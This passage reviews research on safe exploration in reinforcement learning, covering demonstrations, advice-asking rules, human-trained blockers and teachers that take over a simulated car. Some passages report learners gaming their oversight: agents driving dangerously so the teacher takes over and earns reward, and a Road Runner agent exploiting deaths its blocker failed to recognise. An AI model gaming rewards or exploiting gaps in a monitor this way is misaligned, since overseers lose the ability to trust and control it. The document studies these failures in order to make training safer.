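The weights are intractable to calculate for the real world, because the collection of models has to contain the true one, which means including something like every program a computer could run. Plaut and colleagues chose local generalization largely to avoid this problem, but their approach needs reliable distances instead. Cohen and Hutter concede that their learner is tractable only for very simple collections of models. They suggest that approximations requiring less computation may keep the learner's properties, in practice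 or perhaps even in theory, but they have not proved this.

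## Simulation experiments with demonstrations and advice

The learners that come with proofs need perfect distances or a weight for every possible world. The experiments need less, namely some recordings of a teacher, a rule for when to consult the teacher, and a simulator in which crashes do no harm. Some experiments count crashes during training, which is evidence about how safe training was. Others report only the learner's score, which can be high however often the learner crashed along the way.

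### Starting from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of the states a teacher passed through and the actions it took there. Engineers can use it to *seed* the learner's estimates of return, so that from the start they roughly indicate which actions lead to high returns. In their survey, García and Fernández report that seeding drastically reduced how often learners in grid worlds ran into obstacles. Engineers can also use demonstrations for *behavioural cloning*, in which a program learns to predict the teacher's action from the state and then takes the predicted action.

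Neither use of demonstrations keeps later exploration safe. A competent teacher avoids dangerous states, such as the outer row of the ledge, so the demonstrations don't include them.

A policy cloned from demonstrations can make many mistakes even if it never explores. Suppose it picks a wrong action on 1 percent of its steps in familiar states, and that one wrong action takes it to a state no demonstration covers, where it keeps acting wrongly until the run ends. Over 100 steps, it takes about 37 wrong actions on average, compared with one if it could recover at once.

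DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, deals with this by collecting the teacher's answers in the states the learner reaches. The engineers train a clone on the demonstrations and let it run, and the teacher says what it would have done in each state the clone reached. The engineers add these answers to the data, train a new clone on everything collected, and repeat. If the first clone strays onto the outer row, the second is trained on the teacher's answer for that row, which is to step back.

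DAgger improves the final policy by reducing distribution shift, but it does much less for safety during training. The teacher supplies the correct action, but the clone's own action can still be the one executed, so an early clone can walk off the ledge before its successor is trained. To prevent that, the teacher has to act in place of the learner at the right moments, and the learner needs a rule for recognising them.

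### Rules for when to ask

García and Fernández describe two rules that Clouse (1997) tried for deciding when the learner asks the teacher for help. Under the first, the learner asks at regular intervals throughout training. Under the second, it asks when its highest and lowest value estimates for the available actions are close together, since it then has no clear preference.

The second rule works poorly in mazes. A wrong turn there usually adds two steps, one out and one back, so the true returns of the available moves are close everywhere, and the learner keeps asking for advice when it has nothing left to learn. The same problem occurs on the ledge, where the best move is only 2 points better than the worst on the middle row but at least 90 points better on the outer row. A learner with perfect estimates would therefore ask all along the safe middle row and never on the outer row, beside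 the drop. A learner with badly wrong estimates also wouldn't ask if those estimates were far apart.

Hans and colleagues (2008) based their rule on danger. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ, and an action unsafe in a state if it leads to a fatal transition. With τ = −50, a fall from the ledge is fatal but an ordinary step is not. Their teacher is a computed backup policy that maximizes the lowest future reward rather than the total. The learner relies on this policy, and on actions it has already identified as safe, to explore every safe action in every state. This is feasible in a small grid but intractable in a large state space.

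Geramifard and colleagues use a model to estimate the risk that the learner's intended action will lead to a state the designer has marked as forbidden. If the risk is acceptable, the learner goes ahead. Otherwise it takes the teacher's action, which is assumed to be safe. This can prevent the first accident if the designer has marked the right states and knows at least part of how the world responds to actions. The survey by García and Fernández lists both conditions as drawbacks.

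### Asking in unfamiliar states

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both conditions by treating unfamiliarity as the risk. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), uses the same kind of distance test as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, but has no guarantee. It assumes that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

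The learner's memory is a *case base*. Each case holds a state, an action and an estimate of the return from that state. For any state s, the learner finds the distance d(s) to the nearest state in memory and calculates a risk:

risk(s) = 0 if d(s) ≤ θ, and 1 otherwise

The threshold θ is the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher performs the task. States with risk 0 are *known*, and the others are *unknown*.

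In the first stage, the learner copies the teacher, starting with an empty case base. In a known state, the learner takes the action from the nearest case. When the state is unknown, the teacher acts and the learner stores the teacher's action. After 40 to 50 runs of the parking and pole-balancing tasks, the learner hardly needed the teacher and had caused no failures.

García and Fernández compared the result with simply storing every demonstrated state and action. All returns are averages per run:

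| Task | Teacher | PI-SRL's copy | Storing every demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4.75 | almost the same | similar |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, with failures in most runs |
| Hovering a helicopter | −78,036 | −85,130 | consistent crashes |
| Managing a company | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

In an informal helicopter test, even 600,000 stored cases from 100 runs produced a policy that kept crashing. García and Fernández explain that the nearest stored action always differs slightly from what the teacher would do. These differences add up until the helicopter is far from every stored state, where the nearest case is a poor guide. PI-SRL's copy of the teacher didn't crash, although its memory was limited to 49,735 cases. As in DAgger, its cases come from states that the learner's own actions led to. But PI-SRL lets the teacher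 fly the helicopter whenever the learner reaches an unknown state, which basic DAgger doesn't do.

### Improving on the copy

The second stage adds exploration:

1. In a known state, the learner takes the nearest case's action plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the learner is back in a known one.
2. After the run, the learner discards the experience unless the total reward came within 5 percent of the best run so far.
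3. For each known state in a run that passes, it computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, V the estimated return and s′ the next state. If δ is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the old one.
4. It adds the teacher's actions in unknown states as new cases. When memory is full, it deletes the least-used cases.

The noise level σ sets how much risk the learner takes. García and Fernández recommend starting near zero and raising σ until the policy is good or the damage is high. This is easy in a simulator but could crash a real machine.

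The experiments compared the second stage with two other methods: the seeded evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition, and Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive learner, which weighs return against an estimated probability of failure. The totals below are averages over ten repetitions.

In the parking task, the learner steers a car round an obstacle into a garage. With σ = 0.0009, it never hit anything but hardly improved. With σ = 0.09, it earned a total return of 3,053 over 500 runs, or about 6.1 per run compared with the teacher's 4.75. It also had 78.8 collisions, about one in every six runs. The teacher takes a long route round one side of the obstacle. The learner first cut closer to the obstacle and later found a shorter route round the other side, which required exploring near the obstacle. The evolutionary method ended up with a similar policy after more collisions.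 Raising σ to 0.9 led to many more collisions and a lower return.

Pole balancing rewards the learner for keeping the pole upright and the cart centred, so getting better at the task also moves it away from danger. At a high noise level, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 runs and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half.

The helicopter task has twelve state variables and four action variables. With σ = 0.0009, the helicopter never crashed in 5,000 runs, and its total return was −180.1 million. That is about −36,000 per run, less than half the teacher's loss, though García and Fernández call performance at this level weak. With σ = 0.009, the total improved to −75.7 million, but the helicopter crashed a few times. The evolutionary method did slightly better, with −71.3 million, but crashed significantly more often. The risk-sensitive learner crashed often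 during the roughly 3,000 runs it needed to learn its risk estimate.

In the management task, the learner sets ten variables, such as prices and advertising, for a company competing against five hand-coded rivals, and fails if the company goes bankrupt. No company went bankrupt at low and medium noise levels. At a high noise level, PI-SRL had the best total return, 6,693.58 over 100 runs, with a small number of bankruptcies. The risk-sensitive learner went bankrupt too rarely to learn its risk estimate, which illustrates the drawback of learning about danger from accidents.

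García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL had both the best returns and the fewest failures in every task except the helicopter. This is true when all of PI-SRL's noise levels are considered together, but no single level achieved both. The settings without failures had lower returns than the best settings, which had some failures.

Avoiding failures also depends on conditions staying the same. In another parking experiment, García and Fernández raised the standard deviation of the random steering disturbance from 0.1 to 0.3 after the learner had copied the teacher. The learner then kept hitting the wall, even with σ = 0. Its stored actions were no longer safe, and a test that measures the distance between states can't detect a change in an action's effects.

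### Sharing control gradually

With a step-shaped risk function, the learner can also ask the teacher for help too late. Suppose a learner on the ledge has copied the middle-row route. Every move is one square long, so θ is one square. Most outer-row squares are exactly one square from a stored state, and García and Fernández count a state at exactly distance θ as known, so the learner doesn't ask for help there. The next square out is two squares from any stored state and counts as unknown, but the robot has already fallen by the time it reaches that square.

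In a successor, PR-SRL, García and colleagues (2013) replaced the step function with a smooth S-shaped curve that gives the probability φ of following the teacher. As García and Fernández describe it, the learner follows the teacher with probability φ, explores with probability ε, and otherwise uses its own policy. If the curve gave 0.5 at a distance of one square, the robot would follow the teacher on half its outer-row steps, whereas under the step function it would follow the teacher on none. The curve makes the learner less likely to call on the teacher too late, but doesn't rule this out, and the learner uses the teacher more often near familiar states.

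When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, the teacher and the learner can also share a single action. Rosenstein and Barto combine the learner's exploratory action a_E with the teacher's action a_T:

a = k·a_E + (1 − k)·a_T

The weight k is the learner's share of control. If a_E = 0.9, a_T = 0.1 and k = 0.25, then

a = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3

The result is much closer to the teacher's choice. Since a_E already includes the exploration noise, k = 0.25 also cuts that noise to a quarter.

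Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. In the parking task, the teacher drives around one side of the obstacle and a trained learner drives around the other. If the teacher steers −0.5, the learner steers +0.5, and k is 0.5, the car goes straight into the obstacle.

### Advice on a limited budget

Human teachers have limited time, so Torrey and Taylor (2013) gave the teacher a *budget*, a fixed limit on how many times it can tell the learner what to do. The simplest way to use the budget is *early advising*, in which the teacher advises on every step until the budget runs out. On the ledge, a teacher with a budget of twelve would guide the robot along the middle row once and then stop advising.

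*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes two more selective rules. In *importance advising*, the teacher advises only where its own estimates for the best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold. Clouse's rule uses the same gap in the opposite way; here, a large gap triggers advice. With a threshold of 50, the teacher on the ledge would advise only in the outer row. *Mistake correcting* keeps the threshold but also requires the learner to announce its action first, and the teacher advises only if that action is wrong. Both rules direct advice towards serious mistakes, but they require the teacher to watch all the time.

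*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) points out that a learner that asks for advice when it is uncertain stops asking as its estimates settle. If the teacher is away early in training, the learner may learn a poor policy and then not ask for help when the teacher returns. The paper proposes that the learner ask based on how new a state is relative to past advice. To measure this, one neural network has fixed random weights, and a second trains to reproduce its outputs, but only on states where the teacher has given advice. The second network's error stays high in other states, however often the learner has visited them, so the learner still asks there. Ilhan et al. report that this method matched existing ones in general and had significant advantages where those are prone to fail.

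One of the tests is a grid with pits. A run ends with zero points if the learner steps into a pit or takes too long to reach the goal, so the score can't show how often the learner fell in.

The same three researchers stretched a budget by having the learner imitate its teacher. In İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a learner playing Atari games received 10,000 pieces of early advice in a training session of 3 million steps. A separate network then learned to predict the advice. To judge whether a state was familiar, the program ran this network 100 times with different parts of it randomly switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. If they varied little, the learner could use the predicted advice in place of a random exploratory action. It did so between 67,000 and 105,000 times per session, depending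 on the game. The scores are averages over three sessions:

| Game | No advice | Early advice | Early advice plus imitation | Imitated actions that matched the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 68% |

Imitation improved the final score most in Pong, while in Enduro it mainly made learning faster. The last column matters more for safety. In Enduro, nearly half the imitated actions differed from the teacher's, even though the learner used them only in states that the network classed as familiar. Such errors do little harm in the game, but one could be fatal on a narrow ledge.

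Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to time a learner's requests for advice better. Their learner asked when it was more uncertain than usual about its own estimates, and later reused the advice through imitation. To the researchers' surprise, over ten runs in each of five Atari games, it did no better than an earlier method that also used imitation. Both did clearly better in Pong than methods without imitation, so reusing advice seems to have mattered more than choosing when to ask for it.

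These budget experiments all measure scores or learning speed, not harm during training. Advice that speeds up learning may well reduce accidents, but these results aren't enough to show that.

### What a weak teacher does to the learner

A learner that relies on a weak teacher might never surpass it, or might pick up its mistakes. Copying alone does limit the learner, and none of PI-SRL's copies outperformed its teacher. Further exploration can remove this limit. In the helicopter simulation, the learner more than halved its teacher's losses without crashing. In Freeway, Sahir and colleagues used a teacher that scored 28.8, and every group of advised learners finished above 32. Learners without advice also finished above 32, so advice wasn't necessary to surpass the teacher, but it didn't prevent learners from doing so.

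A poor starting policy can make training less safe even when the final policy turns out well. García and Fernández repeated the helicopter experiment with worse starting policies. When the starting policy crashed occasionally, the learner still reached a near-optimal policy, but it crashed more during training than when it started from a crash-free policy. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every run, the learner crashed even more often and got stuck with a mediocre policy.

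A strong player can be a poor teacher. Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man players and had each advise a range of beginners, giving one piece of advice every four steps, up to a total of 1,000. The best player averaged 3,634 points alone and the worst 2,493, but the worst player was one of the two best teachers and improved the score of every beginner it advised. Some other pairings significantly lowered the beginner's score.

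Fachantidis and colleagues explain that a teacher's estimates are valid only for a player who keeps following the teacher's policy, but a beginner who gets occasional advice soon returns to its own policy. On the ledge, an expert might recommend the outer row because it is the shortest route and the expert never slips. A beginner who steps there and then explores at random is in more danger than before.

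The better teachers in this test tended to be steadier players, with scores that varied less relative to their average. A second test with 30 teachers gives only modest support for this pattern. Students' scores had a correlation of −0.3 with their teachers' relative variability, which was statistically significant, and +0.3 with their teachers' average scores, which narrowly missed significance. This is weak evidence that a teacher's steadiness predicts its student's score better than the teacher's own average does.

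Even a competent teacher can slow a learner down. Sahir and colleagues used a teacher that scored 3,705 points in the game Q\*bert. In the middle third of training, learners without advice averaged 1,709 points, while those given early advice averaged 540. The advised learners were still behind at the end, with 2,054 points against 2,679. Learners that also imitated the advice scored similarly low in the middle of training, at 610 to 660 points, but finished at about 3,500 to 3,650.

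## Simulation experiments in which a teacher blocks or replaces actions

The safety of a learner that requests advice depends on its rule for when to ask. A teacher can instead watch every action and decide when to step in. The learner then doesn't have to recognise danger, but the teacher has to notice every danger in time and keep watching for as long as the learner might still do something fatal.

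### A human overseer in three Atari games

*Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans, describes the founding experiment, in which a human oversees a learner playing an Atari game. The human sees each state and the action the learner has picked. If the action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of its reward. A program records each state and action, and whether the human blocked the action. A neural network called the *blocker* learns from these records to predict the human's decisions. Once it predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the human stops watching and the blocker takes over checking every action.

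Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose events in three games to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the learner's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the learner must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means running away from the Coyote. Changing the learner's action at the last moment prevents any of these, so the human needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier. The results therefore apply to dangers that an onlooker can recognize while there is still time to prevent them.

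Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The learner then trained for 12 to 24 hours at full speed with the blocker running. The blocker gives each action a danger score and stops any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold also stops many harmless actions, but a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so the researchers' approach was to start low and raise the threshold only until the learner could learn the game.

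During training, a learner without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the blocker oversaw training, the learners in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate during training fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the lower rate would still mean about a thousand deaths over ten million frames.

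The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other learners, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An early Road Runner blocker did much worse. Losing a life at the right moment in that game can earn extra points, so the learner gains from any kind of death that the blocker fails to recognise. Deaths stayed rare for most of the first 16 million frames, until the learner found one of these deaths and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 in the training set and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

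A blocker's score on its test examples was a poor predictor of this failure because those examples came from the first hours of play. The learner's behaviour kept changing afterwards, which caused a distribution shift in the blocker's inputs. The researchers suggest bringing the human back for further phases of oversight as the shift occurs.

### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues left the comparison learners with only penalties once the human had gone. These learners kept causing catastrophes in all three games, though far fewer than learners without oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward a learner could earn in a whole run, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe.

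The learner's attempts at catastrophic actions had two plausible causes. The type of learner used in Pong draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities, so it might pick a catastrophic action by chance. Or later updates might have overwritten what it had learned about the danger, which is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. To separate these causes, the researchers counted how often a learner under the blocker attempted a catastrophe in Pong. In some tests they made it always take its most probable action, which removes chance. In others they set its learning rate to zero, so the network stopped changing.

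| How the learner picks actions | Attempts per run while learning continues | Attempts per run with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness from the agent's choices while learning continued made its attempts to cause a catastrophe more frequent, so randomness can't be the main cause. Switching off learning cut the attempts to a quarter, and doing both eliminated them. These results strongly suggest that the agent forgets the danger, although they come from only one game. Freezing a network once it is good enough would help make deployment safer, but an agent in training has to keep changing. A blocker makes the agent's lapses harmless, because each attempt is stopped before it causes a catastrophe and still brings the penalty the agent needs to relearn the danger. The blocker therefore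 stays in place throughout these experiments.

### The cost of watching

The human has to watch until the blocker has seen enough attempted catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues calculate the time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a human needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

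C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio ρ was so low because an untrained learner keeps heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped doing so, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with a learner that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

C = 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

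of watching day and night. In eight-hour shifts it would take 333 days, for a rule as simple as keeping out of one part of the screen.

The more careful the learner, the more human time it takes to train its blocker. Training also takes longer when dangers are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner of that period might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have had to watch for at least a year. They propose letting the learner seek out catastrophes early, while a human is there to stop them, which lowers ρ. They also propose that the human take breaks while the learner is in familiar states. This would save a great deal of time, but it requires a test for unfamiliar states that never misses a new danger.

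### What a replaced action does to the learner's experience

A learner whose teacher replaces actions no longer experiences the original environment. If it picks action a in state s and the teacher substitutes a*, the next state s′ depends on a*:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a*)

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state in the original environment, and P′ gives them as the learner experiences them. Suppose a teacher replaces every step over the edge of the ledge with a step to the right and leaves the rewards unchanged. To the learner, a step over the edge then appears to move the robot one square to the right and lose the usual 1 point. The learner has no reason to prefer stepping right to stepping over the edge, so it may well fall soon after the teacher is removed.

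The penalty in *Trial without Error* prevents this by making the blocked action look worse than its replacement. Some of the experiments also had no fixed replacement. The blocker rejected an action with a penalty, and the learner had to choose again. The blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that at least one remained, and therefore cannot protect the learner in a state where every action is catastrophic.

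Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the altered games were harder to learn. Learners with the blocker improved faster and scored much better than those with penalties alone.

Blocking can still prevent the robot from learning the best policy. In the ledge example, if the teacher blocks only falls, the robot can learn the straight route, which has a return of −10. If the teacher also blocks every move onto the outer row except the final move onto the charger, the best remaining policy is the detour, which has a return of −12. The margin of error in the scheme of Abel and colleagues avoids this loss by ensuring that the teacher never blocks an action of the best policy.

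Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studies blocks that depend on how the learner reached a state. In one example, a robot's motor tends to fail after two right turns in a row, so the teacher blocks only the second turn. Chen uses such blocks because the standard proofs that a learner's estimates become correct require it to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible if an action is always blocked in a given state.

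In a four-by-four grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, a learner that may not move right twice in a row can still try every move on every square. If it moves right from the start, it can't immediately move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. If the rule instead allows a move right only immediately after a move down, the learner can never try moving right in the top row, because no move down ends there. Chen proves that a rule preserves full coverage of states and actions if and only if, for every state except the goal and every action, it permits at least one sequence that reaches the state and then takes the action. To check this in advance, the teacher must know the environment, and the environment must be deterministic.

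This condition requires more than keeping the best policy available. If every step carries the same penalty, the best policy on that grid is to take the shortest route, six steps long, and a learner under the second rule can still follow it by alternating moves down and right. The condition is also unsuitable when some actions are catastrophic. A learner that tries every action in every state has to step off a ledge, which is fatal however the robot got to the edge.

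### Teachers that take the wheel

Some earlier schemes for human oversight end the run when danger appears and start again, which is rarely possible in the real world. In later designs, the teacher takes control, drives out of the danger and hands back. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used an automatic teacher, a driving policy that already performs well:

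1. The learner picks an action, which consists of steering and either acceleration or braking.
2. The teacher's policy calculates how likely it would be to take that action itself in the same state.
3. If this likelihood is at least a threshold η, the action goes through. Otherwise the teacher's own action goes to the car.
4. The learner trains on everything that happens. In states where the teacher took over, it also raises its estimate for the teacher's action and lowers its estimates for the actions it would have picked.

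Peng and colleagues derive a bound on the risk during training. If V is the expected number of failures, with later ones discounted by γ, then

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the teacher's action leads to an unsafe one, and K is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule lets through in any state. A stricter threshold makes both 1/η and K smaller. With ε = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, a teacher driving alone has a V of at most 0.001. With η = 0.5 and K = 1, the bound for the learner and teacher together is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 99) = 0.102, about a hundred times as high. The bound also relies on the teacher being safe in every state, including those the learner gets it into. A car one metre from a stationary lorry at motorway speed has no safe action, so the assumption fails wherever the learner can reach such a state.

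The learner collects the reward for the teacher's expert driving during each takeover. Without some correction, it learns to drive dangerously so that the teacher drives most of the way, and then can't finish the task alone. Peng and colleagues therefore set a limit on takeovers per run and subtract a weighted penalty for exceeding it. The weight rises while takeovers are above the limit. A simple version of this adjustment made training highly unstable, so they adopted a method from control engineering that also responds to the accumulated excess and to how fast the excess is changing. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, they report better safety than their baselines both during training and afterwards on unseen roads.

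In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), three of the same researchers, Li, Peng and Zhou, then used a person as the teacher. The person watches the simulated car and takes control whenever they see fit. The learner receives no reward from the environment. It learns to value the person's actions above those the person overrode, to vary its behaviour when the person does not intervene, and to need fewer takeovers.

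The third aim again prevents the learner from driving off the road just to make the person take over, which happened when Li and colleagues removed it. They charge the learner at the first step of each takeover, by an amount that depends on how far its action a differs in direction from the person's action h:

C = 1 − (a · h) / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)

An action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the learner chose (0.6, 0.8) and the person chose (−0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The penalty ranges from 0 for identical actions to 2 for opposite ones. A fixed penalty of 1 performed worse. People react late, so the learner may already be doing the right thing when a person takes over, and a fixed penalty punishes it anyway. But because the formula ignores the strength of an action, a learner that brakes with a tenth of the person's force also receives no penalty.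 Only the first aim, learning to value the person's action more highly, teaches it to brake harder.

Li and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation on safety and success in new traffic scenes, with little human intervention. They used simulators because physical experiments could endanger people.

Takeovers can also save the teacher's time. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first flew complete landings for the drone to imitate, then watched it fly and held down a trigger to take over when it went wrong. The program added each correction to its data and retrained immediately. For the same amount of human interaction, the drone completed the task better than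 with demonstrations alone, and it needed 32 percent less data on average. Unlike in DAgger, the person's corrections control the drone as it flies, so they can prevent a crash as well as provide data.

### Guides and resets prepared in advance

In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a teacher, the *safe guide*, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. The guide has no task. It receives a cost for unsafe behaviour and a small reward for the distance it covers at each step, so it learns to move around widely while keeping its expected cost below a limit. The guide can later help with many different tasks.

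The learner, or student, then starts on the real task, where violations are no longer allowed. The guide collects the first data, and the student gradually takes over. Its reward at each step becomes

r + β log π_g(a | s)

where r is the task's reward and π_g(a | s) is the probability that the guide would take the student's action a. The weight β rises when the student exceeds the cost limit and falls when it is safe. If β is 2, an action that the guide takes half the time loses 1.4 points, while one that it takes 1 percent of the time loses 9.2. At β = 0.1 the losses shrink to 0.07 and 0.46, and the student is almost free to depart from the guide.

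Yang and colleagues report that the method almost completely prevented violations on the new task, and that students learned faster than with a naive guide. A later version, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), adds that starting the student from the guide's policy may work less well than training a new policy that imitates the guide. It also states the main assumption, that the safety penalty for a behaviour is the same in both tasks. A guide trained to avoid one moving obstacle transfers to any destination in the same space, since the destination doesn't affect the danger. If the new task brings a new kind of obstacle, the guide's training doesn't cover it. The safety claim doesn't apply to the guide's own training, in which violations occur freely, so a designer needs somewhere to train the guide without harm.

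*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) describes an automatic teacher with a library of *reset controllers*, programs that return the learner to safety when it starts behaving dangerously. Because it can intervene this way, the teacher doesn't need to know how to perform the task or how the environment works.

The teacher's choice of reset controller affects how fast the learner improves. On the ledge, one controller might return the robot to the start whenever it enters the outer row, while another moves it back by a single square. The robot rarely practises near the charger with the first controller. It gets there sooner with the second, but spends more time beside the drop. The teacher learns when to use each controller from the progress of successive students, and the resulting sequence is a *curriculum*. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on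 Safe Exploration* (2022) points out that this teacher has to be trained beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues report safe and efficient learning in two simulated environments. However, all the protection comes from the reset controllers, so choosing between them doesn't help against a danger that none of them can reverse in time.

### Intervention that fades

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, combine several of these ideas for changing lanes on a simulated motorway. As with the safe guide, their teacher comes from a simpler task without the final reward. It takes over when the learner gets too close to other vehicles. The cost at each step is

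c = max(0, 1 − d/(1.2v))

where d is the distance to the nearby vehicle in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second, so any gap of less than 1.2 seconds counts. At 20 m/s, a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25 and a gap of 6 metres costs 0.75. If the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives from the next step until the end of the run. This rule can't prevent the dangerous approach itself, only what follows from it.

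After each period of training, the threshold τ changes by 0.5 × (r* − r), where r is the share of recent steps on which the teacher was driving and r* is a reference value. An r* of 0.05 worked best. If the teacher drove on 1 percent of steps, τ rises by 0.02 and the learner may get a little closer before the teacher takes over. If the teacher drove on 25 percent, τ falls by 0.10. The lower threshold makes takeovers even more likely, so the share falls only when the learner improves. A rare but serious weakness in the learner would hardly affect the share, so the threshold would keep rising.

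Huang and colleagues also penalize actions the teacher would be unlikely to take, with a weight that rises and falls with the safety cost, as Yang and colleagues do. When the learner trains on the teacher's driving, it gives less weight to actions it would be very unlikely to take itself. The results below come from tests in medium traffic after training, so they measure deployment safety. The two methods with a cost limit use no teacher.

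| Policy | Return | Safety cost | Crashes per 100 runs | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained learner | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75 | 20.26 |
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1 | 18.82 |
| Learner with fading intervention | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1 | 21.80 |
| Expert-guided policy optimization | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3 | 20.66 |
| Copy of the teacher with further training | 44.62 | 0.84 | 3 | 20.48 |
| Cost limit only (PPO) | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5 | 20.31 |
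| Cost limit only (SAC) | 43.57 | 1.69 | 8 | 20.76 |

Safety costs distinguish the methods better than crash rates do, because each test had 100 runs per random seed and the difference between 1 and 3 percent amounts to only a few crashes. During training, the learner with fading intervention had the lowest safety cost most of the time and a low crash rate throughout. Its teacher also took over less often than the teacher in expert-guided policy optimization.

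The advantage nearly disappeared in a harder test, in which Huang and colleagues replayed vehicle movements recorded on a real American highway. Their learner's crash rate rose to 9 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for the further-trained copy of the teacher and 11 percent for expert-guided policy optimization. Replayed vehicles don't react to the learner's car, which may explain part of the increase, but the size of the increase shows how much the low crash rates depend on the simulated traffic.

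Huang and colleagues' theory offers little protection. It bounds how far the joint return of learner and teacher can differ from the teacher's own, but they say it does not guarantee that any safety constraint is met. With their γ of 0.99 and a learner that gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, the bound is tighter than the trivial one only when the teacher's takeovers remove more than 99.6 percent of the disagreement between the two policies, which leaves the learner hardly acting on its own.

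### When the teacher withdraws

A learner can look safe throughout training because its teacher is safe. Huang and colleagues provided the clearest evidence of this by testing their method with parts removed. With only a fixed rule for takeovers, the trained learner crashed in 39 percent of runs in medium traffic. Giving less weight to unlikely teacher actions reduced this to 21 percent, adding a penalty for actions unlike the teacher's reduced it to 6 percent, and adding the fading threshold reduced it to 1 percent. Takeovers alone had therefore taught the learner rather little. One likely reason is that whenever the teacher took over, it drove until the end of the run, so the learner seldom practised getting out of trouble.

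In *Trial without Error*, the blocker stays permanently, so the learner's dependence on it is harmless as long as the blocker works and somebody keeps it running. The driving methods instead aim for a learner that can manage alone, so the learner needs a reason to avoid takeovers, such as a penalty or a limit. But a learner penalised for takeovers gains from any dangerous action that its teacher doesn't notice, just as the Road Runner learner gained from deaths that its blocker didn't recognise.

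### Dangers the teacher does not recognise

Cohen and Hutter's objection applies to all these designs, since a teacher may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that is too complicated for the teacher ever to carry out. A blocker makes the problem worse because its training data labels every action the human lets pass as safe, so it learns to allow the dangers the human misses. The labelling mistakes in Road Runner had a milder form of this effect, and the researchers could correct them because the dangers were obvious on a second look. A second look wouldn't help with the sequences Cohen and Hutter describe. The Atari and driving experiments can't show how serious the objection is, since they use collisions, forbidden zones and similar dangers that any onlooker would recognise.

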